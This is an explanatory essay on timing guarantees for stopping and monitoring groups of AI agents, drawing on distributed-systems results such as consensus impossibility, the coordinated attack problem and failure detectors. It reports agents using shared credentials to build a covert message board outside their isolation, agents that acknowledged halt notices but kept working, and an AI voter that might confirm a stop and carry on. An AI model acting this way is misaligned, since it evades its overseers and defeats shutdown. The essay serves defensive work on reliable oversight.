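# Timing guarantees for shutting down and monitoring systems of interacting AI agents

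## What it takes to stop and watch a group of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a software tool or sending a message, and sees the result before choosing the next. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, where one splits a job into parts, others do the parts, and some start helpers of their own. Someone has to be able to notice when such a group needs stopping, and to stop it. A single program on one machine is easy to stop because the operating system can kill the process. When the agents run on several machines, the controller (the person or program with authority to stop them) has to rely on messages, which take time to arrive.

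Computer scientists know this situation from distributed systems, in which separate machines cooperate by sending each other messages. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that teams of language-model agents share the basic properties of such systems. Each agent has only a partial view, the agents run at the same time, they learn about each other only through communication, and any of them can fail. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, came to the same view after two coding agents, each working without the other's change, both created a database change numbered 267 and the second silently overwrote the first. A controller's information about the agents is likewise always slightly out of date, and its orders take time to reach them.

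### An example system

An example system has a controller, an orchestrating agent that assigns work, and three worker agents, A, B and C. Worker B has started its own sub-agent, D. Every tool call must clear a checkpoint, the tool gateway, before it can have an effect, which is a change outside the agents such as a payment or a deleted file. Orders travel down the tree from the controller to the orchestrator, then to the workers, and from B to D. The gateway reports each call to a monitor, which runs beside the controller and judges whether something is wrong.

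Each worker starts 2 tool calls a second, some of which run for several seconds. A message between any two machines usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 20 seconds. These numbers are invented for the arithmetic, but the layout is realistic. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system with a similar layout, described in *Airlock*, a preprint that nobody has yet replicated. In their system, permissions narrow from parent agent to child agent, and a gateway checks each registered effect again just before it happens.

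### One stop order, stage by stage

Suppose that B begins deleting files it should leave alone. The time from the first wrong deletion until B can do no more damage is a sum:

T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(deliver) + t(apply) + t(finish)

The table gives each term for worker B, once with every message at its usual speed and once with every message slow.

| Stage | What sets its length | Does message delay enter? | Usual delay | Slow messages |
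|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem noticed | One report from the gateway, then 1 second of judging | Yes | 1.05 s | 21 s |
| Decision taken | A person reads the alert and makes up their mind | No | 60 s | 60 s |
| Order sent | The controller's own queue | No | about 0 s | about 0 s |
| Order received | Two messages: controller to orchestrator, orchestrator to B | Yes | 0.1 s | 40 s |
| Order applied | The wait until B's software next checks for orders | No | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
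| In-flight calls finished | The longest tool call already under way | Not the delay of the order | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | | | 66.65 s | 126.5 s |

B keeps starting calls until it applies the order, so it starts about 123 with usual message delays and 243 with slow messages. Slow messages only roughly double the number of calls because the person's minute of thought takes up so much of the total time. If a program decides in a tenth of a second instead, the total drops to 6.75 seconds with usual delays but only to 66.6 seconds with slow ones, which is almost ten times as long. The faster the decision, the more the total depends on how late a message can be.

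For the whole group, the first two terms stay the same, and the controller has to wait for whichever agent is slowest over the other four terms. That may well be D, since an order to D needs three messages in a row, which take 0.15 seconds or a minute.

Real cases show problems at each stage. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations used shared credentials to turn a package repository into a message board. According to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring flagged the activity, but nobody recognized its importance at the time, and the agents kept running. Faster messages would not have helped, because the delay was in the decision to stop the agents. After OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, newly started agents built another message board within two days.

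How long a stop order takes to apply depends on when the agent's runtime (the ordinary code around the model) checks for it. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent whose runtime handles interrupts at four points: after the model produces a plan, just before each tool call, during a call, and before the next round of reasoning. A simpler runtime might check only between rounds. In that case, if B's model has just requested sixty tool calls in one batch, B spends half a minute running all sixty while the stop order waits in its inbox.

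The last term can be long as well. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) passes a cancellation signal to tools that support one, and the others run to completion. *EdgeAgent* (2026) reports a test in which one agent stalled for 53 seconds while waiting on outside processes. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that some software deliberately lets a model call continue generating after the client disconnects, so that the client can reconnect. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that none of six popular agent frameworks reliably blocked tool effects while a run was paused, cancelled or past its time limit.

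A controller should account for work that has not yet run as well as calls in flight. In seven test workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful effects that were still preventable when a late alert fired. Agents had already issued the call for only one of them. The other 75 were going to come from work that had not yet run, so cancelling only the queued calls would not have prevented them.

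The controller can also tell the gateway directly to refuse B's calls. This takes one message instead of two and does not wait for B's runtime, but it cannot stop calls that pass through the gateway before the message arrives.

### How late can a message be?

So far we have assumed that the only possible delays are 50 milliseconds and 20 seconds. The central question is whether a designer may make that assumption, and theorists classify systems by the answer. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) sets out the definitions.

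A synchronous system has a fixed upper limit, known to the designer, on the time from sending a message to its delivery. This limit is called the delay bound and written Δ. A second known limit covers how much slower one machine can run than another. Both limits always hold. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so messages may be quick, but the designer cannot count on it. Asynchronous models often include the assumption of eventual delivery, which means that every message arrives after some finite time, which could be a second or a month.

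Partially synchronous systems lie in between, and they come in two forms:

- A bound Δ exists and always holds, but the designer does not know its value.
- The designer knows Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, the global stabilisation time or GST. Before GST messages may come late or not at all.

Dwork and colleagues explain the difference as a game between a protocol designer and an adversary. In a synchronous system, the adversary names Δ before the designer writes the protocol. In the first form of partial synchrony, the designer writes the protocol before the adversary picks Δ. In the second form, the adversary names Δ, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then chooses when Δ begins to hold. Practical coordination protocols assume partial synchrony, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes in a discussion of failures between agents.

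In the second form, the bound has to hold only until the protocol finishes, so the form is still useful even though no network meets such a bound forever. In the example system, the bound must hold long enough for three messages in a row, plus the time that the orchestrator and B need to pass the order on to D.

Suppose the engineers of the example system have watched the network for a year and never seen a message take longer than 20 seconds. A slower message could still come tomorrow, so 20 seconds is not a guaranteed limit. If they set Δ at 20 seconds anyway, they wait 20 seconds for messages that nearly always need a twentieth of a second. If they set it at 1 second, the system is quick, but the assumption fails every time a message takes longer. Dwork and colleagues warn that if Δ is too small, a protocol that treats lateness as a fault could soon count every machine as faulty.

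Zhan and colleagues ran into the problem on their own testbed. In pilot runs, the three sites confirmed 99% of control commands within 187, 329 and 307 milliseconds, so they planned with a limit of 400 milliseconds. In the main runs, under bursts of traffic, the 99th percentile at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds. Their design still works because it uses the 400-millisecond limit only to choose which actions to block, and keeps its temporary blocks in place until the sites confirm. I think most designers would have used the limit as a timeout, so that the system acts if an expected message hasn't arrived by then.

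### Lost messages and late ones

Losing a message and delivering it late are different faults. Dwork and colleagues call a message lost only if its receiver keeps checking for messages forever and never gets it, so an agent waiting for a stop order can't tell whether the order is lost or still on its way.

The standard way to handle lost messages is to resend them, so the controller repeats the order every second until it receives an acknowledgement. If the link loses one message in ten, each independently of the others, the chance of losing all of the first five copies is 1 in 100,000, and each further copy reduces the chance that none arrives. Theorists use a weaker assumption, the fair-loss link, which is described in *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (Rickmann, 2015). If a sender repeats a message infinitely often, such a link eventually delivers it.

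Resending an order does not give a delay bound. However many copies the controller sends, there is some chance that all of them are lost, so no value of Δ is certain to hold. In effect, resending makes the order less likely to be lost but may delay its arrival. It also works only if the controller keeps running and sending. Because acknowledgements can also be lost, B may receive the same order several times and must ensure that repeats do no harm, which is easy for "stop" but not for "stop the newest task".

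### Safety and liveness

A guarantee about a stop mechanism can be a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, or a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction precise. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. After any finite stretch of execution, the good thing that a liveness property requires can still happen.

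For shutdown, a safety property would be that the gateway lets no further call from B through once it has recorded the stop order. A single such call permanently violates the property. A liveness property would be that every worker the controller orders to stop eventually stops. This sets no deadline, so the property is not violated even if B is still running a year later.

Both are needed because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a controller that never stops any agent will never stop a healthy one by mistake, but it also leaves faulty agents running.

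An operator wants every worker to stop within 30 seconds of the order. Although this requires something good to happen, as a liveness property does, it is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once 30 seconds have passed with B still running, no later event can correct the failure. When messages have no delay bound, eventual delivery can support the promise that B eventually receives the order, but not any deadline that includes the order's travel time. The gateway's promise above is easier to keep because its time limit starts when the order is recorded at the gateway, so it does not depend on how long the order took to arrive.

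### Why AI agents strain the usual assumptions

The classical models describe machines whose steps are short. An agent's step may include a model call that lasts seconds or minutes, and its speed varies a great deal. In Anthropic's published figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, the median turn (roughly, the work between a request and the agent's handing back control) lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, about 60 times the median. A limit on processing time that covers the longest turns is useless for ordinary ones. An agent that has stopped responding also looks the same from outside as one busy with a long task, as Meiklejohn's list of failures suggests. This is a problem for heartbeats, the regular messages a program sends to show that it is still running.

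Tasks may last for hours, so a permission that was sensible at the start may not stay sensible. One solution is a lease, which ends unless somebody renews it. Agents also start other agents. If B starts D just after the controller lists the agents to stop, the list will omit D. Stopping every agent on the list then won't achieve quiescence, the state in which nothing that remains can cause an effect under the stopped authority.

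A shutdown order can arrive on time with part of its content missing. For example, "stop every task except the backup" may arrive in 50 milliseconds without its last three words, and the agent receiving it could then stop the backup too. Agents often write to each other in ordinary language, which Mieczkowski and colleagues list as one of the places where the comparison with distributed systems fails. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a preprint, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected communication faults into agent teams over more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when a message had arrived with part of its content missing.

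### Arriving in time and being obeyed

An agent can also receive an order to stop, understand it and carry on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with a routine server check. The agent chose which commands to run, and after the first or second one a halt notice appeared, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in 0 of 40 trials. They acknowledged the notice in all 20 trials where it appeared in the conversation, but only after finishing the job, and never acknowledged it when it appeared in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the command output.

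This is a single-author preprint with small samples, and newer models have replaced most of those it tested, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents. The distinction between delivering an order and applying it does not depend on those rates. In these trials the order arrived almost immediately but never took effect, so in the sum above, t(deliver) was close to zero and t(apply) was infinite. A better network would not have changed that, and even the most obedient agent cannot act on an order while it is stuck in transit for 20 seconds.

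Code outside the model can enforce a halt whether or not the agent complies. Munirathinam also tried an interceptor, code around the agent that scans each tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one. It stopped 120 of 120 runs across six models. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the interceptor's design. The interceptor still has to wait for the notice to arrive, and because it reads tool results, a halt that comes during a 53-second tool call takes effect when the call returns.

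## What can be proved when message delay has no known bound

Without a known limit on message delay, a designer can still prove that a stop order will take effect, but not by when.

### Slow or crashed

Suppose the controller in the example system has heard nothing from worker B for a minute. B may have crashed a minute ago, or it may still be running and deleting files while the network holds up all of its messages. An asynchronous system allows both, and the controller has to act the same way in each case because it receives nothing from B in either. If it treats B as dead after a minute's silence, it is wrong when B is still running. If it waits until B answers, it waits forever when B has crashed.

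Waiting longer does not help, because the network could always delay the messages further. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, point out that in such a system no process can tell whether another has died or is running very slowly. Theorists call this kind of reasoning an indistinguishability argument, in which they show that two histories look the same to some participant but require it to act differently.

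The same reasoning, applied to B, rules out a guaranteed deadline for stopping it. Suppose a protocol guarantees that B will stop within 30 seconds of the controller's order. The controller sends the order at noon, but the network delivers nothing to B until 12:01. On a second day, the network is just as slow, but the controller never sends the order. Until 12:01, B receives exactly the same messages on both days. B should keep working on the second day, so it also keeps working on the first, past the 12:00:30 deadline.

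Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that if delivery times have no limit, no exchange of messages can guarantee that all participants act within a fixed time of each other.

The argument assumes that B keeps working when it receives no messages. A designer can instead make B's permission expire unless somebody renews it, but then B will also stop when a renewal is delayed, even if nobody wanted it to. The argument also covers only messages, so a person at B's machine can still cut the power on time.

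### Why agreement is harder than obedience

The best-known theorem about asynchronous systems concerns consensus, a harder task than delivering an order. Suppose three controllers share authority over the agents. Each starts with a vote, 1 for "stop" or 0 for "continue", and they have to settle on one outcome. No two controllers may decide differently, both outcomes must be possible (which rules out a protocol that always picks "continue"), and the controllers must eventually decide even if one of them crashes.

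Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system. This holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, at most one participant crashes, and only one participant has to reach a decision. The participants have no synchronised clocks, so the protocol cannot use timeouts.

In this sketch of the proof, the state of the system is "open" if either outcome is still possible and "settled" if only one is.

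The proof first shows that at least one starting state is open. Some set of votes can lead to "continue", and another can lead to "stop". If every starting state were settled, then in switching votes one at a time from the first set to the second, some single controller's vote would change the outcome. But if that controller crashes before it sends anything, the other two receive the same messages whichever way it would have voted. They therefore reach the same decision from both starting states, which contradicts the change in outcome.

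Next, take any open state and any message m waiting for delivery. The network can always deliver some other messages first, and then m, so that the state is still open afterwards. Suppose instead that delivering m always settled the outcome. Then there would be two states, separated only by the delivery of some other message n, where delivering m settles the outcome as "continue" in the first and "stop" in the second.

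- If m and n are for different controllers, their order makes no difference. Delivering m and then n leads to the same state as n and then m, and that state would have to be settled both ways.
- If m and n are for the same controller, let that controller fall silent. The others must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But it may only be slow. When it wakes, it could receive m first, which leads to "continue", or n and then m, which leads to "stop". The others have already decided, so one of these outcomes contradicts their decision.

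The last step is to repeat this indefinitely. The network takes the controllers in rotation and delivers each one's oldest message, each time in a way that keeps the state open. Every message arrives and no controller crashes, yet no controller ever decides. The protocol never finishes because it must allow for a crash, and a crashed controller can't be distinguished from a slow one.

The theorem establishes only that such a history is possible. It need not be likely, since the network would have to deliver messages in an unhelpful order forever. Fischer and colleagues write that their result does not rule out solving such problems in practice. They suggest more realistic timing assumptions, or a weaker requirement such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works if a majority of the participants are alive at the start and none crash after that, so the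 difficulty comes from crashes partway through. Failure detectors, which the next section covers, are another way to avoid the impossibility.

The theorem does not apply to a stop order from a single authority, because the controller has already decided and the agents only have to learn of the decision. If the controller crashes before sending anything, the agents have no order to carry out and may continue, whereas the survivors of a crash in a consensus problem must still reach a decision.

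Orders to resume complicate this, because an agent that receives both "stop" and "resume" ends up obeying whichever arrives last. A single controller can solve the problem by numbering its orders and having agents obey the highest-numbered one they have seen. Two controllers that can overrule each other would first have to agree on the numbering, which is again a consensus problem.

### What eventual delivery is enough for

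If every message is eventually delivered, every agent that keeps running, keeps checking its messages and obeys them will eventually stop. This includes sub-agent D, because the delivery times of the three messages leading to it and the time the orchestrator and B take to pass on the stop order add up to a finite delay.

In the model that Fischer and colleagues use, delivery is guaranteed only if the receiver keeps checking for messages, so an agent stuck forever in a tool call might never get the shutdown order. An agent may also read the order and ignore it, as several did in Munirathinam's trials.

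The agents in between must also stay up. If the orchestrator crashes after telling A to stop but before telling B and C, then B, C and D all keep running. Reliable broadcast solves this by having each agent send a copy of the order to every other agent when it first receives it, before stopping. If the controller crashes after reaching only A, A still forwards the order to the rest. As long as one agent that stays up receives the order, every agent that stays up will receive it. If A crashes before forwarding anything, the order is lost and the other agents keep running, but at least the surviving agents are all in the same position.

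Sending the order down the tree takes five messages, while reliable broadcast takes twenty between the five agents, plus any the controller sends. Reliable broadcast also requires every agent to know about all the others, including D.

An agent has to forward the order before it stops because the others cannot tell an agent that stopped too early from one that crashed. If links can lose messages, it also has to resend each copy until it gets an acknowledgement. If D never acknowledges, A cannot tell whether D has crashed or the acknowledgements are getting lost, so A can never safely stop resending. Dwork and colleagues note a similar limit for consensus: if messages can be lost before GST and the protocol tolerates one crash, then in some execution a working participant never halts. It therefore makes sense to have a separate part of the agent, which needs no AI model, forward orders. The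 part that acts can then stop at once while the forwarding part keeps resending.

Crashes are the simplest kind of failure. A faulty agent could also forward the order to some agents and not others, or make up an order. Dwork and colleagues describe a broadcast method for this case, adapted from earlier work by Srikanth and Toueg. It needs at least 3t + 1 agents to tolerate t that misbehave.

The orchestrator and workers A, B and C form a group of four members, one of which may misbehave. The orchestrator sends the order to everyone, and each member that receives it sends an "echo" to all the members. A member that has echoes from two different members also sends its own, even if it never received the order directly. A member accepts the order once it has echoes from three different members.

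Suppose B works correctly and accepts the order. At least two of its three echoes came from correct members, which send their echoes to everyone and keep repeating them. Every correct member therefore receives at least two echoes and echoes the order too. There are at least three correct members, so each of them receives three echoes and accepts. Before GST this may take any length of time, but after GST the other correct members accept within two rounds of messages. A single misbehaving member cannot forge an order in the orchestrator's name, because one echo is not enough to make anyone else echo it.

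### Stopping at the same instant

Suppose agent A takes money out of one account and agent B pays it into another. If B stops first, A may withdraw money that B never deposits. The operator might want both to stop at exactly the same instant, but messages alone cannot guarantee this.

The classic version is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley below. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

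General A sends "attack at dawn" to General B. A cannot rely on B until B confirms, B cannot be sure the confirmation arrived until A confirms it, and so on. Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof by induction. With no messages delivered, B does not know about the plan, so the generals cannot coordinate. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no number of messages is enough.

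Halpern and Moses use common knowledge to explain why a simultaneous attack cannot be guaranteed. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. A guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses show that the result also holds when every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time. Even a known limit on the delay may not be enough. If a message takes either no time or exactly one second, and the two sides share no clock, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so common knowledge is never reached.

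If the agents share a perfect clock and message delay has a known limit, the controller can send "stop at noon" early enough to guarantee that it arrives before noon. Real clocks differ slightly, so the agents would stop at times that differ by no more than their clocks do. If delay has no limit, the order might arrive after noon.

Most shutdowns don't require agents to stop simultaneously. Halpern and Moses observe that real generals could probably make do with attacks that are not simultaneous, and they define weaker forms of common knowledge to match. Over a network with eventual delivery, an agent that receives a broadcast stop order knows that every other agent has received it or will, which is enough for agents to stop at different times. In the money example, the controller can tell A to stop, wait until A confirms that it has made its last withdrawal, let B pay in what is outstanding,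 and then stop B. This sequence protects the money.

Eventual delivery is essential here. Halpern and Moses show that if the link may fail permanently at any moment, no protocol can guarantee even that when one general attacks, the other eventually will. The result assumes, as before, that neither general attacks if no messages arrive.

Randomness can make disagreement unlikely, but only over many rounds. In a protocol by Varghese and Lynch, the generals exchange messages for R rounds of fixed length. One of them picks a secret number from 1 to R at random and includes it in its messages. Each general counts the levels of "I know that you know" it has built up, and attacks if the count reaches the secret number. The counts never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the counts are unequal and the secret number equals the higher one, which happens with probability at most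 1/R. This bound holds when the pattern of lost messages doesn't depend on the secret number.

Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol could get the chance of disagreement below 1/(R + 1). In their preprint, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum claim to close the small gap between that bound and 1/R, which would make 1/R the best possible. Two agents would then need 100 rounds to reduce the chance of disagreement to 1%. That takes 5 seconds if each round lasts 50 milliseconds, but over half an hour if each round has to allow 20 seconds for a slow message. A system with no delay limit cannot run such rounds, because the agents cannot tell when a round is over.

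### Several controllers

An operator might run three controllers so that one crash doesn't leave the agents without a controller. If any controller can stop the agents by itself, the controllers don't need to agree, but a single faulty one can halt everything. If they must decide jointly, they face the consensus problem and need some assumption about timing.

Dwork and colleagues showed that partial synchrony is enough. In their protocols, no two working controllers ever decide differently, however the network behaves. A decision is guaranteed only after GST, but it may come earlier if enough messages get through. In their simplest model, where controllers exchange messages in numbered rounds, every working controller decides by round GST + 4(N + 1), where N is the number of controllers. With three controllers, that is within 16 rounds of GST.

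Agreement must hold even if GST never comes. If two controllers decided differently, GST could still come just afterwards. That execution would satisfy the assumptions and still contain a disagreement, so a protocol that is correct under those assumptions can never allow controllers to disagree.

To see how the crash-tolerant protocol works, take three controllers, one of which may crash. They take turns as leader:

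1. The leader asks which decisions the others could accept, and needs the same answer, say "stop", from two controllers, itself included.
2. It proposes "stop", and each controller that receives the proposal locks that value and confirms.
3. With two confirmations, the leader decides "stop".

A controller that has locked "stop" rejects "continue" unless it learns that another controller locked "continue" in a later turn. Once two of the three controllers have locked "stop", none can lock "continue" in a later turn, because the leader needs two controllers to accept "continue" and only one can. If lost messages prevent a decision in one turn, the next leader tries again.

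A system needs 2t + 1 controllers to tolerate t that crash or miss messages, and 3t + 1 to tolerate t that behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending different votes to different controllers.

| Faulty controllers tolerated | Total needed for crashes or missed messages | Total needed for arbitrary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Two controllers are too few to survive one crash, because neither can tell whether the other is slow or has crashed. Suppose that controller 1 wants to stop, controller 2 wants to continue, and their messages to each other are slow. Controller 1 has to allow for controller 2 having wanted to stop too and then crashed, so it eventually decides "stop" alone. By the same reasoning, controller 2 decides "continue". In a synchronous system, a controller that stays silent past the deadline must have crashed, and a group could survive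 any number of crashes. Digital signatures also reduce the number of controllers needed to tolerate arbitrary faults in a synchronous system, but Dwork and colleagues proved that signatures do not reduce it under partial synchrony.

Planning only for crashes may be reasonable when the controllers are ordinary, well-tested programs. But an AI agent with a vote could behave arbitrarily in this sense, for example by confirming a stop and then carrying on. Agents that run on the same model may also go wrong together, and the guarantee fails if more than t do. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020) prove in *The Persistence of False Memory* that even with perfectly synchronised clocks, an agent that may behave arbitrarily cannot rule out that its own record of events is false.

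*µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026), a preprint that nobody has yet replicated, applies the same theory to agent communication. It defines a message language for agents on small devices, with four kinds of message (PING, TELL, ASK and OBSERVE). It assumes an unknown GST, fair-loss links, and crashes or missed messages at fewer than half of the agents. It then shows how to express the messages of Paxos, a standard consensus protocol, in this language. For example, the message that opens a vote becomes an ASK and the reply becomes a TELL. The agents therefore have the same guarantees as in Paxos. They never choose two different values, and they reach a decision after GST if they have a stable leader.

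Mallick and Chebolu's theory excludes arbitrary faults and conversations nested without limit. It also assumes a fixed set of agents, but a worker that starts helpers changes the total that "fewer than half" refers to. They report that agents always reached agreement in a test with 30 agents, 5 of which had arbitrary faults. Because their theorem does not cover such faults, the test shows only that these particular faults did not prevent agreement.

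The machine-checked proof shows that the agents never choose two values when some crash. The evidence on timing is weaker. In simulations with up to 2,000 agents, the network lost 1% of messages and delayed the others by 1 to 10 milliseconds, and the slowest message took 130 milliseconds from end to end. A delay limit held from the start of those runs, so they give no evidence about how long agents might wait for a decision when no limit holds yet.

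## Detecting a failed agent with heartbeats and timeouts

When three controllers vote and the current leader stops sending messages, the other two need a rule for when to treat it as failed. A monitor watching worker B needs the same kind of rule. Usually, each program sends heartbeats at regular intervals, and the observer suspects a crash when they stop arriving.

### Completeness and accuracy

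Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, set out the theory. A failure detector is a component on each machine that keeps a list of the programs it currently suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong. A detector may add B, hear from B and take it off again, and two detectors may hold different lists at the same moment. Two kinds of property describe how good the lists are:

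- Completeness concerns real crashes. With strong completeness, every working program's detector eventually suspects every crashed program for good. With weak completeness, at least one working program's detector does.
- Accuracy limits false suspicions. With strong accuracy, no detector suspects a program before it crashes. With weak accuracy, there is at least one working program that no detector ever suspects. Each also has an "eventual" version, which has to hold only from some unknown moment on.

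A useful detector must be both complete and accurate, because it could be complete just by suspecting every agent, or accurate just by suspecting none. The two kinds of completeness and four kinds of accuracy combine into eight classes. Chandra and Toueg reduce these to four by having the detectors send each other their lists of suspects. Each detector adds the names it receives to its own list and removes the sender's name, which turns weak completeness into strong completeness without losing accuracy.

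The best class that a designer can get depends on the timing model:

| Timing model | Best attainable class | False suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, no lost messages | Perfect (strong completeness, strong accuracy) | None |
| Partially synchronous | Eventually perfect (strong completeness, eventual strong accuracy) | They end at some unknown time |
| Asynchronous | None of the eight | They may recur forever |

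The last row follows from two results. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic program can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one controller may crash. Chandra and Toueg show that if most of the controllers keep working, even the weakest of the eight classes of detector is enough for them to reach consensus, so no deterministic program can provide such a detector in an asynchronous system.

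When controllers use a detector in a vote, each one waits until the leader's message arrives or its own detector suspects the leader. Early false suspicions waste some leaders' turns. Once nobody suspects a particular working controller any more, its next turn as leader succeeds. If the detector never becomes accurate, the controllers may never decide, but no two of them decide differently.

### A fixed timeout

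Suppose B's machine sends the monitor a heartbeat every η seconds, and each heartbeat takes between 0 and Δ seconds to arrive. The monitor restarts a timer at each arrival and suspects that B has failed if the timer runs out.

The timer has to cover the longest possible silence from a healthy B, which is η + Δ seconds. This happens when one heartbeat arrives instantly and the next takes the full Δ seconds. Detection takes longest when B crashes just after sending a heartbeat that takes Δ seconds to arrive. The monitor then waits another η + Δ seconds, so detection can take η + 2Δ seconds.

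With η = 1 second and Δ = 2 seconds, the timer needs to be 3 seconds long, and the monitor detects every crash within 5 seconds. If B crashes at second 10, just after sending a heartbeat, that heartbeat may arrive as late as second 12, and the timer then runs out at second 15.

*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) shows how to avoid part of this wait. When the monitor restarts its timer at each heartbeat, the next deadline depends on how long that heartbeat took to travel, even though B sends heartbeats at regular times. The paper's method fixes the deadlines in advance. B sends heartbeat i at time iη, and δ seconds later the monitor checks whether it has received that heartbeat or a later one. If it has, it trusts B until the next deadline. If not, it suspects B until such a heartbeat arrives.

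If δ is 2 seconds, the same as Δ, heartbeat 10 is due by second 12 and heartbeat 11 by second 13. If B crashes just after sending heartbeat 10, it never sends heartbeat 11, and the monitor suspects it at second 13. Detection takes at most δ + η, which is 3 seconds instead of 5, and a healthy B still never misses a deadline. In the example system, where messages can take 20 seconds, the worst-case detection time drops from 41 seconds to 21.

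The limit of δ + η holds even if messages take longer than the designer expected, because a crashed agent sends no more heartbeats and the deadlines do not move. If δ is 2 seconds but some messages take 20, the monitor sometimes suspects a healthy B, but it still detects every crash within 3 seconds. A 3-second timer that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives would also make mistakes on this network and could take 23 seconds to detect a crash.

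The fixed schedule requires B and the monitor to have synchronised clocks. If the monitor's clock may be a tenth of a second ahead of B's, δ must be a tenth of a second longer. Chen also developed a version for clocks that show different times but run at almost exactly the same rate.

The analysis so far assumes that every heartbeat arrives. To tolerate k lost heartbeats in a row, both methods have to wait another kη seconds. A lossy link can drop any number of heartbeats in a row, so the designer can make false suspicions rare but can't rule them out.

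### How good is a monitor?

Chen and colleagues measure a monitor in three ways. Detection time is the time from an agent's crash until the monitor begins to suspect it permanently. Mistake recurrence time is the time between the starts of two consecutive false suspicions. Mistake duration is how long the monitor takes to correct a false suspicion. Dividing the average mistake duration by the average mistake recurrence time gives the fraction of time that the monitor wrongly suspects a healthy agent.

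Two monitors can be right for the same share of the time but make mistakes at very different rates. One might trust a healthy agent for 12 seconds, suspect it for 4, and repeat. Another might trust it for 3 seconds, suspect it for 1, and repeat. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If the controller starts a replacement agent after each mistake, the second monitor also causes four times as many unnecessary replacements.

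With these measures, an operator can calculate the monitor's settings from its requirements. In Chen and colleagues' example, the monitor must detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by an exponentially distributed time that averages 0.02 seconds. Their procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a δ of 20.03 seconds.

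These settings work because three heartbeats can arrive before each deadline. The first two arrive in time unless the network loses them, and each has a 1% chance of being lost. The third is sent only 0.09 seconds before the deadline and misses it about 2% of the time. All three therefore miss about two deadlines in a million. With a deadline every 10 seconds, that is one false alarm in roughly 55 days.

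Multiplying the chances is valid only if heartbeats fail independently, as Chen and colleagues assume, but on a real network they may not. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, sent nearly 6 million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over one week, about ten a second. The network lost only 0.4% of them, but often many in a row. The longest run of losses was 1,093 heartbeats, or nearly two minutes of silence from a healthy machine. Each of the five longest runs lasted over 50 seconds, so a monitor that had to detect crashes within 30 seconds would have wrongly reported a crash at least five times that week.

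### When nobody knows the delay bound

If Δ exists but the designer does not know it, the monitor can lengthen its timer after each mistake. In Chandra and Toueg's version, when a heartbeat arrives from a suspected agent, the monitor clears the suspicion and adds one unit to that agent's timer. Doubling the timer instead reaches a safe length with fewer mistakes.

Suppose the timeout starts at 1 second, the agent sends a heartbeat every second, and the delay bound Δ is 20 seconds and holds from the start. Each false suspicion doubles the timeout, so five of them raise it to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 seconds. The timeout then exceeds η + Δ = 21 seconds, so no heartbeat can arrive late enough to cause another false suspicion.

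If the monitor added 1 second after each mistake, it could make 20 mistakes before the timer was safe. But doubling overshoots the 21 seconds needed, and with a 32-second timer the monitor may take 52 seconds to detect a real crash instead of 41.

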